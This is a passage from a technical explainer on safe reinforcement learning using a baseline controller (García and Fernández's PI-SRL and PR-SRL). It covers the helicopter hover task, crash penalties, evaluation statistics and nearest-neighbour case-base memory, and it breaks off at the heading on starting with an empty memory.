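# Using a sub-optimal software controller as the baseline for safe reinforcement learning

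## Why a learning agent needs a controller that already works

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions and keeping those that bring more reward. In some tasks, trying actions does damage, as when a robot drives off a ledge while learning to steer or a trading program loses the money it manages. Safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field that deals with damage done during learning.

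One approach starts with a baseline controller that can already do the job without accidents, but performs worse than it could. The controller acts where the agent has no experience. Everywhere else, the agent explores cautiously and tries to end up better than the controller. García and Fernández, at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, worked out this idea in detail. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012) introduced PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), and *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019) followed with PR-SRL (Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning).

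### The helicopter task

Both papers use a task from the Reinforcement Learning Competition in which a simulated helicopter must hover as close as possible to a fixed point.

At every step the agent receives the state, 12 numbers that describe the helicopter at that moment: three velocities (forward, sideways and downward), three position coordinates, three angular rates and three numbers for orientation. The agent then chooses an action, four numbers that set the helicopter's controls. The simulator returns the next state and a reward, a single number that scores that step. All 16 variables are continuous, so the agent will almost never see exactly the same state twice and cannot keep a table with one row per state.

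The reward in this task is really a penalty. If the target is the origin and sᵢ is the i-th state variable, then

r = −Σ sᵢ²

The reward is zero for a perfect hover and negative otherwise. Because the drift is squared, a drift of two metres reduces the reward four times as much as a drift of one metre.

An episode is one attempt at the task. For the helicopter it lasts 6,000 steps, which is ten minutes of flight at ten decisions a second, unless a crash ends it sooner. The return is the sum of rewards the agent can expect from a given point onward, R = Σ γᵗrₜ, where the discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) makes later rewards count for less. To compare pilots, García and Fernández mostly use a simpler measure, the mean cumulative reward, which is the total reward in an episode averaged over many episodes.

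A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. The learned policy is the one the agent builds as it learns.

Wind changes how the helicopter responds to a given action, and the simulator adds random disturbances, so the same action in the same state does not always have the same result. An agent therefore cannot memorise one good flight and replay it.

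The helicopter crashes if any of the following happens:

- its velocity along any main axis exceeds 5 metres per second;
- it is more than 20 metres from the target position;
- its angular rate around any main axis exceeds 4π radians per second, or two full turns a second;
- its orientation is more than 30 degrees away from the target orientation.

A crash ends the episode and brings a large negative reward. This penalty has to be large because every ordinary step also brings a negative reward, and an agent could otherwise get a higher total reward by crashing immediately.

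A crashed helicopter is in what the field calls an error state. García and Fernández take this concept from Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki's 2005 work on risk-sensitive reinforcement learning. The error states form a subset Φ of the set of all states, S. When the agent enters one, its control ends, with damage or injury to the agent, the learning system or anything outside it. An episode that ends in Φ is a failure. The states in which an episode ends normally form a separate set, Γ.

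### Why trial and error breaks the helicopter

To improve, a learning agent has to explore, which means taking actions that its current policy would not choose to find out whether they are better. In a common method called ε-greedy, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best so far. An agent that starts from nothing has almost no data at first for judging which action is best, so most of its early actions are close to random, and a helicopter controlled this way does not stay in the air for long.

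Tuning ε more carefully does not solve this, because the agent learns that crashing is bad only from the large penalty that follows a crash. As García and Fernández argued in 2012, an agent that explores randomly has to visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable. It also has to crash repeatedly, since it learns little from one accident in a 12-dimensional space about the other ways to crash.

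Agents that explicitly track danger have the same problem. Geibel and Wysotzki defined the risk of a state s under a policy π as the probability, ρ^π(s), that an episode continuing from s ends in an error state. The value is 1 in an error state and 0 in a normal final state, and in other states it depends on the policy. To estimate ρ from experience, an agent needs examples of failure. García and Fernández adapted this method to the helicopter. In the settings that gave risk the most weight, the agent took until around episode 3,000 to learn the risk function, and the number of crashes fell considerably only after that. Evolutionary methods, which breed populations of neural networks and keep the fittest, also need failures, because random starting networks and random mutations produce some networks that fly badly, and the only way to identify them is to fly them.

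Random exploration is also inefficient. It spends most of its time in parts of the state space that a good policy would never visit, so it needs more data than a real robot can collect. A physical helicopter would probably be destroyed in its first crash, ending the experiment.

Many people instead let the agent crash in a simulator, where a crash uses only computing time. In the drone-hovering environment from *Training a drone hover policy with RL*, a tutorial for the robotics simulator Genesis World, an episode ends when the drone drifts more than 3 metres horizontally or 2 metres vertically from its target, or sinks below 0.1 metres. The environment applies a fixed penalty for the crash, resets the crashed copies and continues with the rest of the batch.

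García and Fernández raised two objections to this plan in 2019. First, some tasks have no simulator. Second, where one exists, behaviour learned in it often performs much worse in the real environment, and a policy that was safe in simulation could be catastrophic outside it. The agent would then have to keep learning on the real machine, which brings back the original problem. The second objection is sound, but they did not test it, because every experiment in both papers runs in simulation. Both papers leave deployment in real environments to future work.

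Recorded demonstrations of competent flying give the agent a better start than random actions. But an agent that only imitates is limited by its teacher's ability, and to do better it has to leave the demonstrated paths. It will eventually reach an unknown state, one that is farther than a set distance from everything in its memory. Nobody can demonstrate every state of a continuous space in advance, and most of those demonstrations would be useless anyway. García and Fernández therefore keep the teacher available throughout learning, so that the agent can fall back on it in unknown states.

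### What the baseline controller has to provide

García and Fernández write π_T for the policy of the baseline controller, which they also call the baseline behaviour or the teacher. Their definition depends on three assumptions.

The controller must be able to demonstrate the task safely, or the agent has no safe place to begin. In the 2012 definition, the agent can also extract prior knowledge from these demonstrations, because PI-SRL begins by copying the controller. The 2019 definition omits this because PR-SRL skips the copying. The controller's safety matters just as much in PR-SRL, though, because the controller flies every step at the outset. If it crashes on its own, the agent has accidents from the first episode (a later section covers this case).

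The controller must also be useful during exploration. In an unknown state, it has to supply an action that makes an error state less likely and helps return the system to familiar states, even if the action isn't a good one. This is a stronger requirement than giving safe demonstrations. A thousand clean episodes show that the controller is safe on the paths it takes itself, but the exploring agent will call on it from other states, some of which the controller would never have reached. García and Fernández concede that no controller can show the correct action for every possible state, so they require only that its action be at least safer than a random one. This is a weak safety requirement, but the method depends heavily on it, and watching the controller fly by itself cannot confirm that it holds.

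Finally, the controller must be sub-optimal, because if it were already optimal, the agent would have nothing to learn. This requirement is unrelated to safety. It also matches what engineers tend to have, since a controller that merely works is usually easier to build than an optimal one.

The wording of this last condition, on the controller's performance, changed from "far from optimal" in the 2012 paper to "below the optimal" in the 2019 paper. The later wording is more sensible because neither algorithm needs a large gap between the controller and the best possible policy, although a large gap leaves more room for improvement. The helicopter controller, which came with the competition software, fits both descriptions. It does not crash, but its mean cumulative reward of about −78,036 per episode leaves a lot of room for improvement.

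### Why the teacher is a program

Most earlier work on learning from a teacher used human teachers. García and Fernández use pre-built software because, in some tasks, the agent may query the teacher every few seconds for hours.

In the 2019 helicopter experiments, PI-SRL encountered on average about 667 unknown states per 6,000-step episode, or more than one query per second of flight. The experiments ran for 5,000 episodes, which at real-time speed is about 833 hours, or almost five weeks of nonstop flying. No human pilot could keep answering queries for that long, and the advice of one who tried would get worse as the days went by. The obstacle is practical, though. García and Fernández accepted in 2012 that a human teacher could give the advice, and that might work for a task with few queries.

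The method treats the controller as a black box that takes in a state and returns an action. The agent never needs the source code, so the method is easy to add to an existing controller, whether that is a set of hand-written rules or something much more elaborate.

One drawback of a black-box controller is that it gives no indication of how reliable its actions are. In 2012 work that García and Fernández discuss, Lisa Torrey and Matthew Taylor had the teacher give advice more often in states where it was much more confident than the learner. PR-SRL ignores the teacher's confidence and considers only how familiar the state is to the learner. If the controller is also unreliable in an unfamiliar state, the agent still hands over control, and the algorithm cannot detect the problem.

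### From policy reuse to PR-SRL

The earliest work behind the method aimed to speed up learning, not to make it safe. In *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2006), Fernández and Veloso reused policies that an agent had already learned for other tasks. Their exploration rule, π-reuse, follows an old policy with some probability and the new policy the rest of the time. They tested it on a robot that had to find a goal in a simulated office, where trying to drive into a wall left the robot where it was. An old policy with its goal in the same room helped a great deal, while policies for very different goals made learning slower than starting from scratch. *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Inter-Task Transfer Learning* (2010) extended the technique to transfer between tasks. PI-SRL (2012) added safety as a goal and introduced the baseline controller, but instead of π-reuse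 it used a simple switch, in which the controller acts in unknown states and the agent acts in known ones. In 2019, García and Fernández combined the two approaches in PR-SRL, which replaces the old policy with the baseline controller and makes the probability of following it depend on how far the agent is from the states it knows.

In 2006, the borrowed policy only suggested where the reward might be, so bad advice wasted time. PR-SRL also relies on the policy to keep the helicopter in the air, where bad advice can cause a crash.

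### The other test tasks

The 2012 paper tests PI-SRL on three tasks besides the helicopter. In car parking, the agent steers a car at constant speed past an obstacle and into a garage, and fails if the car hits the obstacle or a wall. In pole balancing, it moves a cart to keep a pole upright for 10,000 steps, and fails if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees or the cart strays more than 2.4 metres from the centre of the track. In SIMBA, a business simulator, it runs a virtual company against five hand-coded competitors. It sets ten variables, such as the selling price and the advertising budget, in each of 52 rounds, and fails if losses exceed 10 per cent of net assets.

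SIMBA is a useful example because it differs from the other tasks. Its state has 12 variables, like the helicopter's, but its error state is bankruptcy, and the definition of the baseline controller applies to it unchanged. García and Fernández kept only the helicopter and SIMBA for PR-SRL.

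## Measuring the controller before learning starts

An experimenter obtains the helicopter controller's mean cumulative reward, about −78,036, by running the controller alone for a number of episodes. García and Fernández call the result the estimated utility of the controller, U(π_T). If the controller flies N episodes, and rⱼ,ₜ is the reward at step t of episode j, then

U(π_T) = (1/N) Σⱼ Σₜ rⱼ,ₜ

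The episodes used to measure the controller are as safe as the controller itself, because the agent isn't exploring yet. The learned policy is later scored with the same formula, and some methods add the constraint that its score must not fall below the controller's.

The helicopter's score averages about −13 per step over 6,000 steps. The reward is minus a sum of squares, so a helicopter that hovered motionless 3.6 metres from its target, with no other error, would get the same score. The actual score combines penalties for drift, speed and rotation.

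The 2012 paper gives scores for the other three tasks, each on its own scale. In pole balancing, each step earns up to 1 point, depending on how upright the pole is and how close the cart is to the centre. A perfect episode of 10,000 steps would earn 10,000 points. The hand-made controller averages 9,292, or 93 per cent of the maximum, which seems to conflict with the paper's requirement that a baseline controller be far from optimal.

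In car parking, the agent earns up to 10 points for stopping in the garage, with more points the closer it stops to the centre. It loses 1 point for hitting a wall or the obstacle and 0.1 points for every other step, so a slow route lowers the score even when it is safe. The controller averages 4.75 points. In SIMBA, the score is measured by profit, and the controller makes a mean of 5.24 million euros over the 52 rounds, or roughly 100,000 euros a round.

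### The price of a crash

The controller's score can be used to estimate how large the helicopter's crash penalty has to be. At −13 per step, a helicopter that crashes at step 1,000 avoids losing about 65,000 points over the remaining 5,000 steps. Without a crash penalty, its total would be about −13,000, whereas the near-optimal policy that García and Fernández tested, which never crashes, averages −13,940. An agent that maximised its total would therefore do better by crashing after 100 seconds than by flying almost perfectly for ten minutes.

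The penalty therefore has to exceed what the crash saves, which is about 13 × (6,000 − t) for a crash at step t. A fixed penalty of 50,000 would be too small for any crash in about the first 2,150 steps.

The competition solved this by making the crash penalty equal to the worst total that the helicopter could still have collected, so carrying on is never worse than crashing. At the crash limits, with all three velocities at 5 metres per second, all three coordinates at 20 metres and all three angular rates at 4π, the helicopter loses about 1,750 points in a single step. At that rate, the penalty for a crash at step 1,000 is about 8.7 million points.

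Pole balancing doesn't have this problem because its rewards are positive. If the pole falls at step 1,000, the total reward is up to 9,000 points lower than it could have been, so the designer doesn't need to add a penalty for falling.

### Four policies and their crash records

For one of the 2012 experiments, García and Fernández also prepared and measured four starting policies for the helicopter, which differed in how safely they flew. A starting policy is what the agent's memory holds when exploration begins. One of the four was a safe copy of the baseline controller, two were worse than that copy and one was much better. A later section covers what the agent learned from each. These were the policies' scores before learning, with the controller's own score for comparison:

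| Policy | Mean cumulative reward | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal policy | −13,940.1 | none |
| Baseline controller | −78,035.93 | none |
| Safe copy of the controller | −85,130.11 | none |
| Poor policy | −91,723.89 | occasional |
| Very poor policy | −108,548.03 | in nearly all episodes |

The means in the middle column rank the policies sensibly, but they don't show that the boundary between safe and unsafe policies lies between the third row and the fourth. The safe copy scores about 9 per cent below the controller it imitates, and neither of them crashes. The poor policy does crash, even though the gap between it and the safe copy is smaller, at less than 8 per cent.

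Similarly, in pole balancing, García and Fernández tested a naive copy of the controller that stored every demonstrated state and action. It let the pole fall or ran off the track in most episodes, but its average score was still 8,055, only 13 per cent below the controller's. It presumably kept the pole up for most of each episode before failing, and so collected most of the points.

The helicopter means are also hard to reconcile with the competition's crash penalty. The full penalty for a crash halfway through an episode would be about 5.2 million, nearly fifty times the very poor policy's average loss, yet this policy crashed in nearly every episode. Either its crashes came in the last few seconds of the ten-minute episodes or, as seems more likely, the published averages include a much smaller penalty or none. García and Fernández (2019) describe the penalty only as a large negative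 reward, so readers can't calculate a crash rate from a mean.

A large crash penalty would have separated the poor policy from the safe copy much more clearly. But it would also have made the mean nearly useless for judging how well a policy flies, since a single crash would outweigh the differences among dozens of ordinary flights. It is better to report crashes and flight quality as two separate numbers.

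### What to record beside the mean

The most obvious addition is the failure rate, the share of episodes that end in an error state. The 2012 paper gives the means of the four starting policies to one or two decimal places but describes their crashes only in words such as "occasionally". That could mean one crash in ten flights or one in five hundred, which would call for very different decisions about a real helicopter.

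*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated test tasks for safe reinforcement learning, gives every task a cost signal separate from its reward, for example for touching a hazard or exceeding a speed limit. A policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode stays below 25, and a method wins a task only if its policy earns the highest reward among the safe ones. That threshold suits tasks in which violations are minor and don't end the episode. For a helicopter that would be destroyed by its first crash, the equivalent threshold would be zero.

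The spread of the episode totals, usually measured by the standard deviation, also matters. Two controllers can have the same mean even if one flies every episode about equally well and the other alternates between excellent and alarming flights. However, a small spread doesn't prove that a controller is safe, because one that hits the same wall at the same moment in every episode has almost no spread. García and Fernández, following Geibel and Wysotzki, make this point to explain why they define risk through error states rather than the variance of the return.

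The experimenter should inspect the worst episodes individually. If the controller comes within a metre of the position limit and recovers, the episode does not count as a crash and barely changes the mean. The near miss still matters because an exploring agent will soon add its own disturbances.

The mean is least informative about how close the controller comes to the error states, because the reward and the crash limits use different scales. A sideways speed of 4 metres per second and a drift of 4 metres each reduce the reward by 16 points per step, but the speed is at 80 per cent of its limit and the drift at only 20 per cent. Tilt is a more extreme case. The simulator stores orientation as a quaternion, a way of writing rotations in which a tilt of 30 degrees around one axis comes to about 0.26. The penalty is the square of that, about 0.07 points per step, so a helicopter could hover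 at the edge of the orientation limit and lose almost no reward.

García and Fernández checked this margin directly. They rescaled each of the 12 state variables so that 1 marked its crash limit, and plotted all the states in the agent's memory on a radar chart, which gives each variable its own axis. The safe copy's states clustered near the centre, while those of the poor and very poor policies lay very close to the error states. An experimenter who prefers a single number can record the highest fraction of its limit that any variable reached in each episode.

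The pole-balancing controller shows why this is worth doing even when the score is good. It earned 93 per cent of the possible points without failing, but some of the states the agent copied from it were close to failure. The agent then explored boldly from the copied states, and 126 of its 243 failures came in the first third of the 12,000 trials. Failures became rarer as the known states moved towards the centre, where the rewards were higher.

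These measurements hold only for the conditions in which they were taken. In the car parking task, García and Fernández normally added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the steering, and the agent never crashed when it explored only slightly. They then raised the noise to 0.3 and switched exploration off. The same stored policy, with the baseline controller still acting in unknown states, hit the wall repeatedly. For the helicopter, the trial flights should therefore cover the full range of wind that the agent will meet.

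### How many episodes are enough

The helicopter's disturbances are random, so an average over a few flights depends partly on chance. The standard error measures this effect and equals s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the episode totals and n is the number of episodes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual 95 per cent confidence interval as the mean plus or minus t × s/√n, where t is about 2 and slightly larger for small samples.

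An invented example shows the scale of the problem. Suppose that two policies really do differ by 6,594 points, as the safe copy and the poor policy do on paper, and that the totals of each have a standard deviation of 12,000. (The true means come from the table above, but the standard deviation is made up.)

With 16 episodes each, the standard error of each mean is 12,000/√16 = 3,000. The standard error of the difference is √(3,000² + 3,000²), or about 4,243, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about ±8,700 around the difference. That margin is larger than the difference itself, so the comparison can't show whether the true means differ. With nine times as many episodes, 144 each, the standard error of each mean falls to a third, or 1,000, and the interval shrinks to about ±2,800, which is narrow enough to show the difference clearly.

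*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) recommends reporting both the standard deviation and the confidence interval where appropriate, because they measure different things. In the example, the interval shrinks as the flights accumulate, but the standard deviation stays near 12,000. The standard deviation matters to someone deciding whether to stand near the helicopter, because it measures how much individual flights vary.

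The formula works best when the totals are distributed roughly symmetrically, but a few crashes with large penalties give them a long tail on one side. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that scores in the field are often skewed in this way and suggests the bootstrap instead. The experimenter draws n episodes at random from the n recorded ones, allowing repeats, and computes their mean. After doing this several thousand times, the experimenter takes the range of the middle 95 per cent of the means as the interval. The bootstrap only reuses recorded episodes, so if none of the recorded flights crashed, none of the resampled ones will either.

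A controller that has not crashed in testing may still have a significant crash rate. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, to estimate how often a training run reaches a certain stage of its task. If none of 50 runs reaches that stage, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate is 0 to 7.1 per cent. The same calculation applies to crashes, so a controller that has flown 50 episodes without crashing could still crash in one flight out of fifteen.

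For zero events in n trials, the upper end of the interval is 3.84/(n + 3.84). After 1,000 episodes without a crash it is about 0.4 per cent, which could still mean around 19 crashes over the 5,000 episodes of a helicopter experiment. Lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,840 crash-free episodes. At ten minutes each, that is nearly four weeks of continuous flight on a real machine, although a simulator can run them much faster. An experimenter therefore needs far more flights to show that a controller rarely crashes than to measure its average score.

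Comparing a learned policy with the controller requires counting training runs as well as episodes. The controller is fixed, so each episode is an independent measurement of it. But training an agent gives a different result each time, depending on the seed that starts the random number generator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from one seed an anecdote. Even a thousand test flights of one trained agent measure that agent well but provide very little information about the learning method.

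The García and Fernández papers average their main comparisons over ten independent runs, which still looks respectable. Tomilin and colleagues found that their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. They settled on ten seeds and tested each final policy for 128 episodes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2021 analysis by Agarwal and colleagues of a popular set of Atari games, in which comparing average scores from only five runs per game produced false positives more than half the time.

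Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging. This makes sense for comparing learning algorithms, since one unusual run can distort an ordinary mean. But if all the runs with crashes are in the worst quarter, the interquartile mean leaves out the runs that matter most for safety. It can therefore replace the mean score, but not the record of crashes across all runs.

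*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* runs every variant of its method on the same 50 seeds, takes the difference between variants on each seed, and averages those differences. An experimenter can pair a controller with a learned policy in the same way, by flying both through the same sequences of simulated wind, so that neither scores better just because it had better weather.

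### Choosing among several controllers

Sometimes an engineer has several usable controllers, perhaps an old set of hand-written rules and a few policies trained for other conditions. PR-SRL assumes that someone has already picked one. Fernández and Veloso (2012) showed in *Learning domain structure through probabilistic policy reuse in reinforcement learning* that average reward can be used to pick one, using the simulated office from their earlier work.

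Policy reuse measures a policy by W, its mean discounted cumulative reward per episode. The reuse gain of an old policy i, Wᵢ, is the average reward an agent collects while it learns the new task with π-reuse, an exploration strategy that follows policy i part of the time. The gain therefore depends on how much the old policy helps a learner, not on how well it performs alone. This distinction is useful for a baseline controller because trial flights of the controller alone don't test it in the unfamiliar states where an exploring agent will use it. But the agent can measure the gain only by exploring, which may cause accidents.

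At the start of each episode, the agent picks one policy from the old ones and the new one it is building. It picks policy j with probability

P(j) = e^(τWⱼ) / Σₚ e^(τWₚ)

This rule is called softmax selection. Policies with higher gains get higher probabilities, and the parameter τ sets how strongly the agent favours them. Fernández and Veloso start τ and all the gains at 0, which makes every policy equally likely, and then raise τ by 0.05 per episode. The agent therefore tries a wide range of policies at first and later mostly picks those with the highest gains. It explores with π-reuse if it picks an old policy, and follows the new policy without random exploration if it picks that one. Either way, it uses the episode's reward to update the gain of the policy it picked.

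In one experiment the agent chose among four old policies and a new one, each with a 20 per cent chance of being chosen. Three of the old policies had goals far from the new goal, and their gains settled below 0.05. The fourth had a similar goal, and its gain reached 0.15.

If the three weak policies are at exactly 0.05 and the new policy stays at 0, then after 100 episodes, when τ is 5, the formula's terms are e^0.75 ≈ 2.12 for the similar policy, e^0.25 ≈ 1.28 for each weak one and e^0 = 1 for the new one. They add up to about 6.97, so the agent picks the similar policy 30 per cent of the time, each weak one 18 per cent and the new one 14 per cent.

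By episode 500 the new policy had passed 0.3. With τ at 25, the formula gives it a 97 per cent chance of being chosen and the similar old policy about 2 per cent, so the agent has almost stopped using the old policies without anyone having to decide when. When Fernández and Veloso supplied only policies with distant goals, the agent soon stopped relying on those too, and learned about as fast as a purely greedy agent starting from scratch.

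In the office task, an episode earns either a reward for reaching the goal or nothing. In the helicopter task, every episode's total reward is negative, so a starting gain of 0 is higher than any real flight can achieve. Unless the starting values were changed, the agent would keep choosing policies it had not yet tried until it had tried them all, including the very poor one and its own untrained policy.

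The scale would also be a problem, because differences of several thousand points would outweigh the other terms in the formula. One remedy is to divide each mean by 108,548 and add 1, which puts the very poor policy at 0 and a perfect hover at 1. The safe copy then scores about 0.216 and the poor policy about 0.155.

If these two were the only candidates and their solo scores stood in for their reuse gains, the agent would choose the poor policy in about 42 per cent of episodes at τ = 5. After 500 episodes, at τ = 25, it would still choose that policy in about 18 per cent, although the table above already shows that it crashes. An engineer with several controllers should therefore screen them by their crash records first, and use average reward only to choose among those that pass.

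## Storing the controller's behaviour, or starting with an empty memory

After choosing a controller, the engineer has to decide what the agent's memory should contain when it begins to explore. The memory can start with a copy of the controller's behaviour, as in PI-SRL, or start empty, as in PR-SRL. Both algorithms use the same kind of memory.

### The case base

The memory is a list of cases, called the case base. Each case consists of a state the agent has been in, an action to take there, and a value, which estimates the return from that state onward. A helicopter case contains 17 numbers: 12 for the state, 4 for the action and 1 for the value.

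When the helicopter reaches a new state q, the agent finds the stored state s with the smallest Euclidean distance from it:

d(q, s) = √( Σⱼ (qⱼ − sⱼ)² )

where qⱼ and sⱼ are the j-th variables of the two states. The agent then performs the action stored with that nearest state. It doesn't average over several neighbours, so the action stays the same all around one stored state and can jump halfway to the next.

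The nearest stored state may be too far from the state q to be a useful guide. If the distance between them is at most θ, q is known and the agent can use the stored action. Otherwise, q is unknown.

The list can't grow forever, because searching it takes longer as it fills up. García and Fernández speed up the search with k-d trees, a data structure that lets the computer skip most of the entries, but they also set a maximum number of cases, η. When the list exceeds η, the agent deletes the cases it has used least often. (The pseudocode in both papers has this subtraction the wrong way round. The number to delete is the size of the list minus η.)

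Other researchers have proposed deleting the cases that contribute least to the accuracy of the whole memory, but finding them requires repeated passes through the list. A rule that needs less computation may discard a case that the agent needs only in rare emergencies. If it does, the agent usually treats the state as unknown again and lets the controller act, so losing the case doesn't necessarily cause a crash.

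### Setting θ and η from the controller's own runs

An engineer can calculate both numbers by running the controller alone, before the agent explores. The threshold θ is the mean distance between successive states in a run of n states:

θ = [d(s₁, s₂) + d(s₂, s₃) + … + d(sₙ₋₁, sₙ)] / (n − 1)

A state is therefore known if it lies within about one ordinary step of a stored state.

The maximum η depends on how much the runs differ from each other. The engineer runs the controller several times from the same starting state and compares every run with the first. If Dᵢ is the largest distance between the i-th state of the first run and the i-th state of any other run, then

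η = n + Σᵢ ⌊Dᵢ / θ⌋

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down.

Suppose a robot on a flat floor passes through the points (0, 0), (3, 4), (3, 8) and (6, 8), measured in metres. The three steps are 5, 4 and 3 metres long, so their mean, θ, is 12/3 = 4 metres. If the robot is later at (4, 5), it is in a known state, because the nearest stored point is 1.4 metres away, which is less than θ. At (12, 8) it is in an unknown state, because the nearest stored point is 6 metres away.

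Suppose that the other runs stray from the first by at most 0, 3, 9 and 13 metres at the four points. Dividing by 4 and rounding down gives 0, 0, 2 and 3, so η = 4 + (0 + 0 + 2 + 3) = 9. If no run had strayed by as much as 4 metres, η would have been 4, because the first run would cover all the others.

For the helicopter, the procedure gives θ = 0.3 and η = 49,735 cases. An episode has 6,000 steps, so the spread between runs accounts for nearly 44,000 of those cases, or more than seven per step. In pole balancing, where García and Fernández added only a tiny amount of noise, the procedure gives η = 12,572 for an episode of 10,000 steps, or about one extra case for every four steps.

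The formula for η is only a rough guide. It can underestimate because it counts intervals along a line, while the helicopter can stray in 12 dimensions, and covering them all at the same spacing could take far more cases. It can also overestimate, because two runs that follow the same path a second apart look very different when compared step by step, even though the stored states of one would cover the other. García and Fernández present both rules as heuristics that worked in their tasks.

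### Copying the controller step by step

PI-SRL's copying stage starts with an empty case base and repeats the following procedure:

1. The agent finds the stored state nearest to its current state.
2. If the current state is known, the agent performs the stored action.
3. If the state is unknown, the agent asks the controller, performs the action it returns, and stores the state and action as a new case with a value of 0.
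4. At the end of the episode, the agent deletes any cases above the maximum η.

The controller chooses every action at first, and fewer as the memory fills. In car parking and pole balancing, almost every action came from memory after 40 to 50 episodes. In SIMBA, the business simulator, this took about 25 episodes. The car never hit anything and the pole never fell during the copying runs that García and Fernández show.

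The finished copy is defined as safe if, from any known state, it leads only to other known states and never to an error state. The engineer can observe that the agent has almost stopped querying the controller and doesn't crash, but the copying procedure doesn't prove that the copy is safe in this sense.

The stored values are still 0. To fill them in, the agent runs the copy for more episodes and averages the returns that follow each stored state's first appearance in an episode. It needs these values later to judge whether a changed action is an improvement.

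### Why recording everything fails

García and Fernández informally tried a seemingly simpler method with the helicopter, in which they let the controller fly, recorded every state and action, and used the whole recording as the case base. After 100 episodes they had 600,000 cases, about twelve times the maximum that PI-SRL uses, but the copy of the controller built from them still crashed continually.

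The helicopter never returns to exactly the same state, so the action recorded for the nearest state differs slightly from the one the controller would choose, and the helicopter drifts slightly off course. The next lookup starts a little farther from the recorded states and returns a slightly worse action. Eventually the helicopter is somewhere the controller never flew, and the nearest recorded case is useless.

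*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on this effect. If a copy makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the states that the expert visits, it can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps on its own, because one mistake can take it to states where it makes many more. With one mistake per million steps, the bound is about 0.003 mistakes for a 52-round SIMBA episode but 36 for a 6,000-step flight.

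This fits what García and Fernández found in their other tasks. Recording everything worked in SIMBA and in car parking, where episodes are short, but failed in pole balancing, where an episode lasts 10,000 steps. The tasks also differ in many other ways, so episode length may not be the only cause.

The T² bound counts actions as right or wrong, which doesn't suit a helicopter whose controls can take any value in a range. For such tasks, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. One result covers systems in which disturbances die out on their own, but it applies to smooth copies of the expert, and nearest-neighbour lookup isn't smooth. Another shows that the problem can affect any method that learns only from recordings of the expert when the system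 is unstable, meaning that a small disturbance can grow, as when a balanced pole begins to tip. These are worst-case results, so they don't prove that every copied controller must fail on an unstable system, but they suggest that recording another 100 flights wouldn't reliably fix the problem.

An invented growth rate shows how much the length matters. If a deviation grows by 1 per cent per step, it is 1.7 times as large after 52 steps and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000.

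### Asking the controller where the copy goes wrong

Ross and colleagues solved the problem with DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that collects the expert's actions for the states that the copy itself reaches. It first trains a copy on the expert's recordings. It then runs the copy, records the action the expert would have taken in each state, adds these records to the data and trains a new copy on everything. After enough rounds, the extra cost of the best copy grows roughly as uTε instead of T²ε. Here ε is the error that remains on the states the copies visit, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

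The improvement therefore depends on how quickly the expert can recover from the copy's mistakes. If it needs only a few steps, u is small, but if one wrong action ruins the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T and the new bound is no better than the old one. A baseline controller for PI-SRL needs the same ability to recover.

PI-SRL's copying stage also queries the controller in states that the copy reaches, but more cautiously than DAgger. In its simplest form, DAgger lets an early copy run unaided and uses the expert only to label the states, so the copy could crash a real helicopter. In PI-SRL, the controller takes over as soon as the copy reaches an unknown state. PI-SRL also queries the controller less often, because it never does so in known states. As a result, if a stored action is wrong for a state within θ of the one it was stored with, the copying stage doesn't correct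 it.

More recent work suggests that questioning the expert repeatedly may be unnecessary. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) that an experimenter can avoid exponential error growth by adding random noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, so the recordings include the expert's corrections. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, sufficiently large noise worked about as well as more complicated methods that question the expert repeatedly.

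The proof assumes that the expert can recover from limited disturbances. That is plausible for a good helicopter controller, but someone has to check it before deliberately disturbing a real helicopter. PI-SRL would also save less than pure imitation, because it still needs the controller to be available later, when the agent explores.

### How good the copies are

The copies that PI-SRL produces are safe but usually score worse than the controller. García and Fernández report these thresholds, memory limits and mean scores for their four tasks:

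| Task | θ | η | Controller | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parking | 0.01 | 207 | 4.75 | almost the same |
| Pole balancing | 0.02 | 12,572 | 9,292 | 9,230 |
| Helicopter | 0.3 | 49,735 | −78,036 | −85,130 |
| SIMBA | 100 | 513 | €5.24 million | €4.02 million |

The pole-balancing copy loses less than 1 per cent of the controller's score, but the SIMBA copy loses 23 per cent of the profit, even though its episodes are far shorter. Errors have less time to build up into a failure in a short episode, but the SIMBA copy can still make a mediocre decision in every round.

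The loss in SIMBA more likely comes from nearest-neighbour lookup itself than from the small memory. When García and Fernández stored all 1,300 cases from 25 episodes, instead of at most 513, the copy earned 3.98 million euros, slightly less than PI-SRL's copy. Even 1,300 points are very few for a space with 12 state variables, and the nearest one may call for quite different prices and budgets.

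### Starting with an empty memory

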